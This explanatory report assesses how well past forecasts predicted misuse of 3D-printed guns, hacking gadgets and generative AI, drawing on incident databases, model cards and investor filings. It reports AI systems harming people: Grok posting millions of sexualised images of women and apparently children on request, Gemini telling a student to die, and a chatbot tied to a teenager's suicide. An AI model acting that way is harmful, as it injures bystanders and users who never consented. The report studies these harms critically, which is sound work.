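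The last row comes from *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026). Home-made guns were about 6% of the guns New York police had seized by August 2026. Seizures of home-made guns were well below their level at the same point in 2024, but the police said printed guns were still increasing.

Schumer was right about the kind of harm and at least some of the offenders. In one early case, a convicted felon in Wisconsin made guns in his basement and traded some for drugs. When agents searched the house in November 2021, they found a printed pistol that an airport-grade metal detector could not detect. The seizure, which ATF calls the first documented one of its kind, came eight and a half years after Schumer's warning.

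Counts of recovered guns do not measure the harm they do. In December 2024, a man allegedly used a printed gun to kill the insurance executive Brian Thompson in Manhattan (The Trace, 2025). Seizure totals can also make the number of working guns seem larger than it is. New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026) reported a seizure of more than 300 "firearms, parts, and ammunition", of which five were working printed guns.

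People who print guns often get guns in other ways too. The National Crime Agency's *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed* describes a man, sentenced in England in November 2026, who had also bought 35 blank-firing guns and three antiques. In the United States, David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center told NPR that printed guns have mattered less where ordinary guns are easy to get, and are spreading fastest where gun laws are strictest.

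### Orben's cycle of technology panics

The psychologist Amy Orben argued in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that public alarm about technology follows a pattern. People notice a new technology spreading, usually among children, and blame it for social problems. Politicians then ask scientists whether it is harmful. The scientists have no theory from studying the previous technology, so they start again with basic questions, such as how many hours children spend on the new one. Before the scientists have firm answers, people begin to worry about a newer technology.

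In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and in films. Orben compares such worries with later ones about television, video games and social media, and finds that researchers kept asking the same questions and learned little from earlier answers.

That is good evidence that alarm recurs, but it does not show that any particular alarm was false. Examples picked because people panicked are a biased sample, as are examples picked because of a scandal. And Orben is writing about how ordinary use affects young people, not about misuse.

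The Flipper Zero case still resembles the early part of the cycle. Keirstead accused the Canadian government of making policy from "fake YouTube videos", and the consultation on which devices thieves use came three months after the minister announced the ban.

### Telling a false alarm from a prevented harm

People who issue warnings can reasonably reply to lists of failed predictions that some harms stayed small because a law, a design change or a high price limited them. In those cases, the warning may have been a self-defeating forecast, meaning one that helped prevent the harm it predicted.

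Gun kits are a partial example. In August 2022 a federal rule began to treat certain kits as firearms. Traces of home-made guns grew by 41% in 2022 and by 1% in 2023. Everytown reports that recoveries of guns from Polymer80, once the largest kit maker, have fallen by 43% since 2022. It credits regulation and lawsuits, including its own campaign. A forecast that extended the 2021 trend would have been too high, and the intervention is a likely reason. Printed guns kept increasing over the same period, so some offenders may have switched to them.

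The best evidence of whether a safeguard prevented misuse comes from places or products without it. Suppose one country requires a recording light on lapel microphones and a similar country does not. If police in both countries receive two reports of secret recording per 100,000 devices, the light probably prevented little and the warning was a false alarm. If the rate is two in the first country and 30 in the second, the light probably prevented most of the harm.

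Comparing places that prepared for a threat with places that did not can mislead when protection spreads between them. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and little went wrong. Countries such as Italy had prepared much less and also had few problems, but they used a lot of software that American companies had already repaired. Their experience therefore doesn't prove that the threat was exaggerated, as some critics claimed.

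Timing and failed attempts also help show whether a safeguard prevented a misuse. A safeguard cannot have prevented a harm that was already absent before the safeguard took effect. If people wanted to commit the misuse but the safeguard stopped them, some should have left traces of failed attempts, such as blocked orders, seized devices or online requests for a way around the safeguard. The same checks apply to OpenAI's 2019 staged release of GPT-2, an early text generator.

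| Evidence | PlayStation 2 | Flipper Zero | Printed guns, 2013 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a strong safeguard apply? | No, Japan soon eased its controls | No ban; Canada asked retailers to limit sales | No, copies of the files stayed in circulation |
| Did the harm appear without one? | No known case | No officially confirmed theft known to the maker | Rarely |
| Most likely explanation | False alarm | False alarm so far | Correct about the harm, but years too early |

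### What kept the harm down

An offender who already has a good tool needs a reason to change. Let B be what the offender gains from a tool and C its full cost, including money, skill, time and the risk of arrest. A new device is attractive only if

B(new) − C(new) > B(old) − C(old)

and the left-hand side is above zero. For a car thief in 2023, a key programmer could start the engine and a Flipper Zero generally could not, so the cheaper gadget lost on B. For a weapons maker, the console's chips offered nothing that separate parts lacked, and using them meant extra work. For most American criminals in 2013, a printed pistol was worse than an ordinary one and harder to obtain, because somebody first had to print it.

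By contrast, people began misusing AirTags within months of launch, because a $29 AirTag gave a jealous ex-partner better tracking than many older devices and took almost no skill to use.

Any of these terms can change after launch. Better printers and designs lowered C(new) and raised B(new), making printed guns more attractive. Strict gun laws raise C(old), which fits Pucino's observation about where printed guns are spreading. A forecaster who concluded in 2016 that nobody wanted printed guns would have been describing that year's conditions. A more useful forecast would have been that the harm would stay small until printing a reliable gun became easier than buying one illegally, with a yearly check on whether that had happened.

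In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed requiring every 3D printer sold in the state to include software that blocks the printing of common gun parts. If the proposal becomes law and recoveries of 3D-printed guns then fall in New York but not in similar cities elsewhere, the software probably contributed to the decline. The comparison would be imperfect because New Yorkers could still buy printers in New Jersey.

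## How accurate were early forecasts of generative AI misuse?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The first forecasts of its misuse correctly predicted much of the fraud and propaganda that followed, and the timing was right for some of it. They included little about fake sexual images of women, although by 2019 nearly all deepfakes online (videos in which software gives one person another's face) were already of this kind.

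### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described attacks that AI might make possible within five years. Its 26 authors included staff of OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory, and the digital-rights group EFF. They drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. They presented their scenarios as plausible illustrations and expected criminals to think of others, so a scenario that never happened is weaker evidence against the report than a failed prediction would be.

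| Domain | Main scenarios | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Personalised phishing; impostors on video calls; automated hacking; chatbots that negotiate with ransomware victims | Impersonation fraud from 2019; automated hacking mostly after the five years |
| Physical | Drones or driverless cars that deliver explosives; self-aiming rifles; swarms; a robot assassin | Mostly confined to war |
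| Political | Automated surveillance of dissidents; fabricated videos of leaders; personalised propaganda; floods of false information | All have occurred, with less effect on elections than many people feared |

The central argument of the early forecasts, which has held up well, was that AI would lower the cost of personalized fraud enough to make people with little money worth attacking. A fraudster who writes a personal message to each victim succeeds more often than one who sends everybody the same email, but researching each victim takes time. To use invented figures, suppose the research takes an hour, worth $20, and one message in 100 succeeds. The average successful fraud must then bring in more than $2,000 to make a profit. If software writes equally good messages for two cents each, the average successful fraud needs to bring in only a little more than $2.

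Brundage and colleagues were less accurate about physical attacks. In one of their scenarios, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb enters a German ministry, recognises the finance minister and rolls towards her. There is no publicly documented attack of this kind. Islamic State had already dropped grenades from drones, but people steered them, and a terrorist who can steer a drone gains little by programming it to find its own target. Armies had a better reason to try, because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. The forecast misjudged attackers' motives and the effort required more than it misjudged what the technology could do.

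The report's surveillance scenario closely resembled a system already in use. In the scenario, police arrest an office worker because a predictive system has flagged his online rants and his purchase of smoke bombs. In the month the report came out, Human Rights Watch described a police system in Xinjiang, in western China, that combined data on residents and flagged people for investigation, some of whom police then detained.

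### GPT-2 and the model too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI instead released a much smaller version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

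OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. During the model's nine-month staged release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) monitored forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, they reported finding discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the participants showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals in this way.

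GPT-2's output could already deceive readers when a person selected the best samples. Researchers at Cornell University had each version of the model continue a real New York Times article, then picked the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's text credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest versions, the rate was about 75%, similar to the rate for genuine articles.

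OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most of the posts a detector flags can be human-written if machine-written posts are rare. If 100 of 10,000 forum posts come from the model and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it will flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts will be machine-written.

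OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably prevented little harm. Before the staged release was finished, students at Brown University had published a similar model, and OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger ones. No visible wave of misuse followed either those models or the full release. GPT-2's limitations are a more likely explanation. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still difficult to get the model to produce convincing messages consistently without much human oversight.

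They also made a better but less publicized forecast, that an easy public interface could let unskilled people misuse language models, though it was "hard to predict exactly when" this might occur. ChatGPT provided such an interface three years later. In May 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified 49 sites written largely by AI, and two years later it had found more than 1,200. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, had used its models without gaining much of an audience. The 2019 warning was right about the kind of harm but wrong about how capable the model it concerned was.

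### Ranking the crimes of the future

News of GPT-2 broke during a workshop on AI and crime at University College London. The 31 participants were 14 academics, 10 people from the police, defence and government, and seven from companies. Over two days, small groups rated possible crimes on four scales: harm to victims, gain to the criminal, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. For each scale, they placed the crimes on a grid with room for only one at either end and four in the middle, so they could not rate every crime as severe.

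The organisers put the average ratings for 18 crimes on a common scale and combined them:

Severity = min(achievability + difficulty of stopping, harm + gain)

The formula uses the smaller of the two sums, so a crime doesn't rank high if it is terrible but impractical, or easy but trivial. For example, a crime with sums of 1.5 and 0.2 scores 0.2, while one with sums of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.8, even though both total 1.7.

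In the results, published in 2020, participants ranked audio and video impersonation highest. The rest of the top group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Impersonation, phishing and fake news have since become familiar. The blackmail forecast has partly come true. In June 2023 the FBI warned that criminals were turning ordinary photographs into fake nudes to extort money, and in 2025 one hacker used AI to tailor ransom demands to the victims. No well-documented terrorist attack has yet involved a driverless car. However, the participants were looking up to 15 years ahead, so their ranking can't be fully judged until 2034.

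AI-assisted stalking, a category that included domestic abuse, was in the lowest group. The participants recognised how damaging it is but rated its harm low because each offence has a single victim and so cannot be scaled up. This reasoning was mistaken, since a crime can also have many victims when thousands of offenders each attack one person, as the AirTag reports later showed. Sexual deepfakes had no category of their own.

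### Sexual images

The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, about 100 pages long, covers sexual deepfakes in one paragraph. Reddit users had begun sharing face-swapped "adult videos" in late 2017. Brundage and colleagues treated these as an early sign that people would stop trusting video, and Reddit's crackdown as an example of what platforms can do. The paragraph does not mention harm to the women whose faces appeared in the videos.

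The Oxford workshop took place before these videos spread, which partly explains the omission. But the participant list includes no organisation that supports victims of sexual or domestic abuse. Someone from a women's shelter would probably have asked what a jealous ex-partner could do with the technology, as advocates did when Apple announced the AirTag.

In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as in December 2018. It reported in *The State of Deepfakes* that 96% were pornographic, and that all the people shown in deepfakes on the dedicated pornography sites it studied were women. A forecaster in early 2018 could have predicted this by assuming that people would make more of what they were already making as the tools improved.

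The tools soon became much easier to use. The first face swaps required many pictures of the victim, a powerful computer and time. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude produced a fake nude from a single photograph of a clothed woman. Its creator withdrew it within days, but copies circulated. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the model itself. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the model leaked 12 days later, and anyone with a copy could run it without the company's filters. By September 2023, 34 "nudify" services were drawing 24 million visitors a month, according to the research company Graphika.

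Around the turn of 2026 the same abuse moved onto the social network X, where users replied to women's photographs by asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. At that rate, about 190 images a minute, Grok would have taken less than an hour and a half to produce as many images as Deeptrace had found videos on the whole internet. The estimate does not establish how many of the images showed real people who had not consented.

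xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users and later announced blocks on editing real people into revealing clothes. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. The company had been warned. In August 2025, when it launched an image generator with a "spicy" mode, the watchdog group The Midas Project cautioned that people could easily turn it into an undressing tool.

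The episode also exposed a weakness in "central access", a safeguard that Brundage and colleagues had proposed for study. Under central access, people use a model through its provider, who can forbid harmful uses and limit how fast anyone produces material. xAI had this control over Grok on X from the start, but it imposed the relevant limits only after a public outcry. Brundage and colleagues had asked how well a provider could recognise malicious use, but in this case the requests were public and easy to recognise, and xAI was not willing to refuse them.

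### Fraud and other reported misuse

The early forecasts were most clearly right about fraud. In March 2019, a year after the Malicious Use report, criminals reportedly used a cloned voice to persuade the head of a British energy company to transfer €220,000. The report had also suggested that chatbots might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call with what seemed to be several colleagues but were all fakes.

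The UCL participants imagined impostors calling elderly parents in their children's voices, a fraud that US authorities were warning about by 2023. The participants also expected individuals to be easier targets than institutions. That may be true in most cases, but the Hong Kong fraud shows how much more a company can lose. Nobody knows what share of fraud involves AI, because victims often can't tell a cloned voice from a skilled human impersonator over a poor phone connection.

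*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an analysis led by Google DeepMind, examined 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine in ten, people exploited the tools' normal functions, such as copying a voice or generating a picture. The rest were attacks on AI systems themselves, and almost all of those were research demonstrations. The analysis found only two real-world attacks, one of them an attempt by artists to stop AI companies from copying their work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had devoted much space to poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool AI systems. Such attacks take skill, and most offenders could get what they wanted by using the tools' normal functions.

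Marchal and colleagues took their cases from media reports. A case could involve more than one tactic, and fake sexual images of adults made up 22 of the 249 tactics they counted, or 9%. Deeptrace's figure was 96%, but the two are compatible because Deeptrace counted videos, whereas a news report about a nudify app counts once however many people use the app. Ranking harms by press coverage will therefore underestimate abuse that is common and private. Still, Marchal and colleagues noticed a disturbing pattern of pupils making fake nudes of classmates to bully them. All the victims of sexual images made for harassment were female.

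### Elections

Influencing public opinion was the most common goal in the DeepMind analysis, at 27% of cases. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had predicted both fabricated videos of politicians and messages tailored to voters in swing districts. It was right that people would try these things, but that doesn't show whether their attempts worked.

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Many commentators expected large numbers of fakes to decide elections that year, but this did not happen. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 political deepfakes and found no deceptive intent in half of them. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta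 reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024, though Meta has an interest in reporting a low number and fact-checkers miss private messages. Britain's Alan Turing Institute also found no evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of the American election.

The forecasters were right that AI would make lies easier to produce, but the difficulty of producing them had rarely held propagandists back. A political party or a foreign agency could already write a false story in minutes. Getting people to notice it and change their vote was harder, and better fakes helped less with that.

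Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, reports that spending on these ads by the US midterms of November 2026 was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. This multiple should be treated with caution, because it implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on such ads in 2024, and the earlier count may have missed many. About 90% of the 2026 ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

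Much of the political advertising made with AI was not misuse. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) describes uses ranging from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it. The spending shows that campaigns adopted the technology, but not that it changed how people voted. It also reveals a gap in the 2018 forecast of who would use AI. Brundage and colleagues wrote mostly about bots, intelligence agencies and authoritarian governments, and less about domestic political groups that buy advertisements openly.

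### Help for novices in biology

The 2018 report has no scenario about biological weapons, although a biosecurity specialist attended the workshop. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, who had co-written the report and was by then chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that without safeguards, AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. He specified a harm, a type of offender and a period, from mid-2025 to mid-2026.

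A trial in the summer of 2025 tested one part of the forecasts about biological misuse, that AI models would help novices with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

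The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6% to 12%, the trial would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it with about 76 people in each group. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those available in late 2026.

AI helped novices far more with tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with AI models got over 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet. The two groups did about equally well on one set of long virology questions. Together the trials suggest that people who feared a sudden rise in dangerous amateurs overestimated how much written advice can replace laboratory practice, at least with the models of 2025.

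The absence of a known AI-assisted biological attack is weak evidence about the accuracy of these forecasts. Such attacks were extremely rare before AI, and Amodei's forecast applied only if safeguards were lacking. AI companies have since added filters for dangerous biology questions. If those filters stopped somebody, the warning helped prevent what it predicted, and outsiders would probably never find out.

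### Scoring the three forecasts

The biology forecast came later and is not in the table. The GPT-2 column covers both OpenAI's original warning and the follow-up report.

| Element | Malicious Use report (2018) | GPT-2 warnings (2019) | UCL ranking (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Fraud, propaganda and surveillance: hit. Robot attacks by terrorists: no known case. Sexual images: mostly a miss | Fake news and spam: hit, but with later models | Impersonation and phishing: hit. Driverless vehicle attacks: no known case. Sexual images: mostly a miss |
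| Who does it to whom | Criminals and states: hit. Men and boys against women and girls: miss | Unskilled users, once an easy interface exists: hit | Fraudsters: hit. Abusers of individuals: ranked too low |
| Scale | No number: cannot be scored | No number: cannot be scored | Ranks without numbers: cannot be scored |
| Timing | Five years: right for voice fraud and surveillance, too early for most automated hacking | No date: cannot be scored | Up to 15 years: open until 2034 |
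| Safeguards | Central access: failed with Grok when the provider did not use it | Staged release: others published similar models before it ended | Software may not detect fakes reliably in the long term: open |

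## Do the risks that developers, researchers and companies list match recorded incidents?

Developers list the risks of the AI models they publish, researchers compile catalogues of risks, and companies have to warn their investors about risks. Several studies have compared these lists with incident databases, which are public collections of reported harms involving AI. Developers seldom mention fraud and other deliberate misuse, which are common in the databases, and companies tell investors little about harms to the public. These gaps are hard to interpret, because the lists had other purposes and the databases depend on what journalists cover.

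### How an incident gets into a database

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, modelled partly on the accident records that helped make flying safer. Members of the public submit news articles and other documents, and editors group all reports of one event under a single number. Incident 3, the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, had 18 reports by 2020. McGregor noted that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging, more sensational or both.

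The database held 1,460 incidents by 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Just 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions, and most of them submit stories they happen to read. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor with 9,218 incidents. The monitor uses software to collect and sort news articles, which finds more cases but can list one event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

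The two databases also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, whereas the OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. For example, the millions of sexualised images that Grok generated could be recorded as a single incident.

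Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Losses compound across the stages. In a hypothetical case where 90% of harms of some kind get through each stage, 53% end up in the database. If only half get through each stage, fewer than 2% do.

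### What developers leave out

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model card is a short document describing what a model does and where it fails. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including duplicates.

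The researchers' list was the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. Rao and colleagues used the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025 for actual harms. They sorted the entries in all three lists into the repository's seven categories to compare each category's share of each list. The first row of the table combines two categories.

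| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias or toxic content, and technical failure | 81% | 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

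Developers wrote mostly about risks they could measure. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of their mentions but 27% of incidents, and technical failures made up 37% of mentions but 24% of incidents. Only about 4% of their mentions concerned malicious use of any kind, while fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents.

Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers overlook malicious use too, but the evidence for that is weaker. The gap is only five percentage points, and part of it may come from the fact that people classified the repository's risks while a language model, GPT-4o, classified the incidents. When they tested GPT-4o on the repository, it put 32 risks into malicious use that people had put elsewhere, about 3% of the total. If it did the same with the incidents, the real gap is smaller. An error of that size could not explain the gap between 4% and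 22% for developers.

Even when developers mentioned a risk of misuse, the wording was often too vague to be useful. In the card for a text-to-video model, one developer warned that the model "outputs realistic faces". This could refer to fraud, blackmail, fake news or nothing harmful, and it leaves out who would do what to whom.

### Why a share of mentions is not a probability

The table's 4% figure for malicious use is the share of developers' listed risks that fell into that category, not a forecast of how likely malicious use was.

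A risk's share of a developer's list does not show how likely the developer thought it was. Suppose the developer of a voice-cloning model lists nine technical flaws and adds that fraudsters will use the model to impersonate people's relatives. If half of the later incidents are frauds, the developer seems to have underestimated the danger, because fraud makes up only 10% of the list, even though the developer predicted exactly this misuse. Listing ten more technical flaws would cut fraud's share to 5% without changing the developer's opinion of it. A developer who considered fraud almost certain could also write the same list as one who gave it a 1% chance. These lists cannot receive a Brier score because they do not state probabilities.

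Copying distorts the shares further. Of the cards' risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates, probably because developers who adapt someone else's model often keep its card. Rao and colleagues included duplicates in the comparison to capture how often developers report each risk. If a developer forgot to list fraud in one popular card, that omission may count thousands of times.

The models and the incidents are also poorly matched. The incidents include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and an image search for "CEO" in which the first female result was a Barbie doll. Someone who publishes a small translation model has little reason to warn about either. Comparing each model's card with incidents involving that model would be fairer, though news reports often don't identify the model.

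Many of the incidents also happened before July 2024, when Rao and colleagues collected the cards. A developer who added a warning after reading about a deepfake scam was not making a forecast. To test foresight, researchers need lists of risks with known dates, which companies' reports to investors provide.

### What companies tell investors

Companies with shares traded in the United States must describe their important risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and can be held liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company had filed reports both before and after.

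Language models assigned each incident, and each passage about an AI risk, to one of 24 risk types. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, their labels agreed closely with a human coder's. An incident counted as disclosed beforehand if the company's filings already mentioned that type of risk. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about harmful AI content. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention this type of harm before or after the incident.

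| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 | 99 | 944 |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 | 950 | 957 |
| **Total** | **852 (44.8%)** | **1,049 (55.2%)** | **1,901** |

Companies never disclosed the risk type in 950 cases, or 50%. Of the 1,049 cases without an earlier disclosure, only 99 (9.4%) led to one, when many should have if companies learned from incidents. Companies kept the risk type in their filings after 845 of the 852 incidents they had covered, usually leaving the passage unchanged or making only general edits. A company's earlier disclosures therefore predict its later ones far better than the incident itself does.

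The results differ greatly by kind of harm. Companies disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as crashes, false answers and security holes, either before or after the event. They did so for 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. The figures fall to 62% and 1% if we count only disclosures made before the event, which are the better test of foresight.

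Companies that list many risks will match more incidents by chance. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year. After shuffling, companies would have disclosed 29% of social system harms beforehand, compared with the actual 1%, so chance cannot explain the low rate. For system failures, the shuffled figure was 54%, not far below the actual 62%, so much of the apparent success there reflects which companies had incidents and how many risks they listed.

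Fraud falls between these extremes. In 42% of fraud incidents, the company involved never disclosed that type of risk. In most of these cases, an outsider or a user misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims bore the losses, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

### How the matching changes the result

A looser definition of a match makes companies look better informed. With seven broad risk categories instead of 24 types, the share of incidents whose risk was never disclosed falls from 50% to 42%. If a warning about any AI harm counts, the share falls to 26%. For social system harms it falls further, from 98% to 58% and then 33%. With the broad categories, a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers counts as disclosing damage to the news media, because both belong under misinformation.

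Even the count of 24 types overstates how well the listed risks match recorded incidents. Two language models separately checked 94 of the matches, and each judged that 89 of the company passages described the kind of harm that occurred. But almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a match when its Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations. That statement would fail as a launch forecast because it gives no victim, scale, date or safeguard. Most of the sampled Tesla matches were specific, however, because the company had told investors to expect accidents involving death or injury.

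Companies now disclose far more risks, and the share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Longer lists match more incidents even without better foresight, and the timing suggests that companies were responding to growing general concern about AI. The proportion of companies warning of any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Of the 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new risk type, only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at that company.

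### Why filings are weak evidence of foresight

Securities law requires companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would want to know about. A company can lawfully leave out a harm that its engineers predicted in detail if the harm would cost too little to affect the share price. At a very large company, even an incident that injures several people can be too small to matter to investors. This may explain why Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72.

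Lawyers can add a standard paragraph about AI risks without asking the engineers, so a disclosed risk doesn't prove that anyone designing the product had thought about it. Internal documents, such as those that the plaintiffs quote in the AirTag lawsuits, are better evidence, but they usually become public only when someone sues.

The filings are especially uninformative about misuse. Malicious use made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that Allmendinger and colleagues could match. Many reports of misuse did not identify a company that provided or used the system. Private companies don't make these filings, which excludes OpenAI, linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

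### Who is harmed, and what tests overlook

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents by hand. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, about 40%, more than any other cause. The paper recorded problems with how people used the systems 301 times, and problems with development and testing 118 times.

Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake video. Testing whether a chatbot invents facts mainly protects the user. It does not help a woman whose classmate puts her photograph into an image generator, because the model is doing what the classmate wants. Li and colleagues argue that protecting bystanders requires testing how people use a system, and that even this will probably not be enough.

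An earlier analysis by De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues reached nearly opposite conclusions. It covered 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most harmed the direct user and were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, since a faulty recommendation system mostly affects its own users, while a voice cloner is useful for deceiving others. But the earlier team used language models to classify the incidents, so the method may explain some of the difference.

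Li and colleagues also had a category for developers who failed to anticipate a plausible use, and applied it only six times. News reports seldom reveal what a developer expected, so the category was hard to apply, and the low count doesn't show that developers foresaw nearly everything else.

Children are often harmed by systems they never used. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, examined 1,331 incidents involving minors, 86% of them from the OECD's monitor. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447, or a third. The coders gave each incident one main cause:

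| Main cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| How organisations deployed, designed or governed the system | 779 |
| Misuse | 297 |
| Technical failure of the model | 196 |
| Handling of private data | 59 |

Developers often test a model by checking its answers one at a time. This can miss the danger in a long conversation, which can end badly even if no single message breaks a rule. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who formed an attachment to a chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. In another case, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. The detector made an ordinary mistake, but the harm came from a procedure that sent armed police without anyone confirming the alert. A test of the detector's accuracy would not have covered that procedure.

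The figure for misuse is probably too low. Of the 447 sexual incidents, the coders put 138 under "violation of contextual norms", which counts as a deployment failure, and only 100 under malicious use. Many of the 138 may involve someone deliberately making sexual images of a child. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their coders agreed only moderately about causes and treat those results as provisional.

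### Harms that rarely make the news

All these studies depend on databases that are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events with a clear link to AI and a victim willing to speak publicly, especially in English. One of the databases that Li and colleagues used defines an incident as "sudden". Harms that build up slowly, happen in private or affect people with little access to journalists are much less likely to appear.

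The mix of harms also varies between incident collections. Fraud and manipulation made up 15% of incidents in Rao and colleagues' analysis but 12% in *RiskNet* (2026), another dataset compiled from news. Malicious use as a whole made up 22% of incidents for Rao and colleagues and 43% for Allmendinger and colleagues, who used more databases and later incidents. How well a developer's list matches recorded incidents could therefore depend on the collection used.

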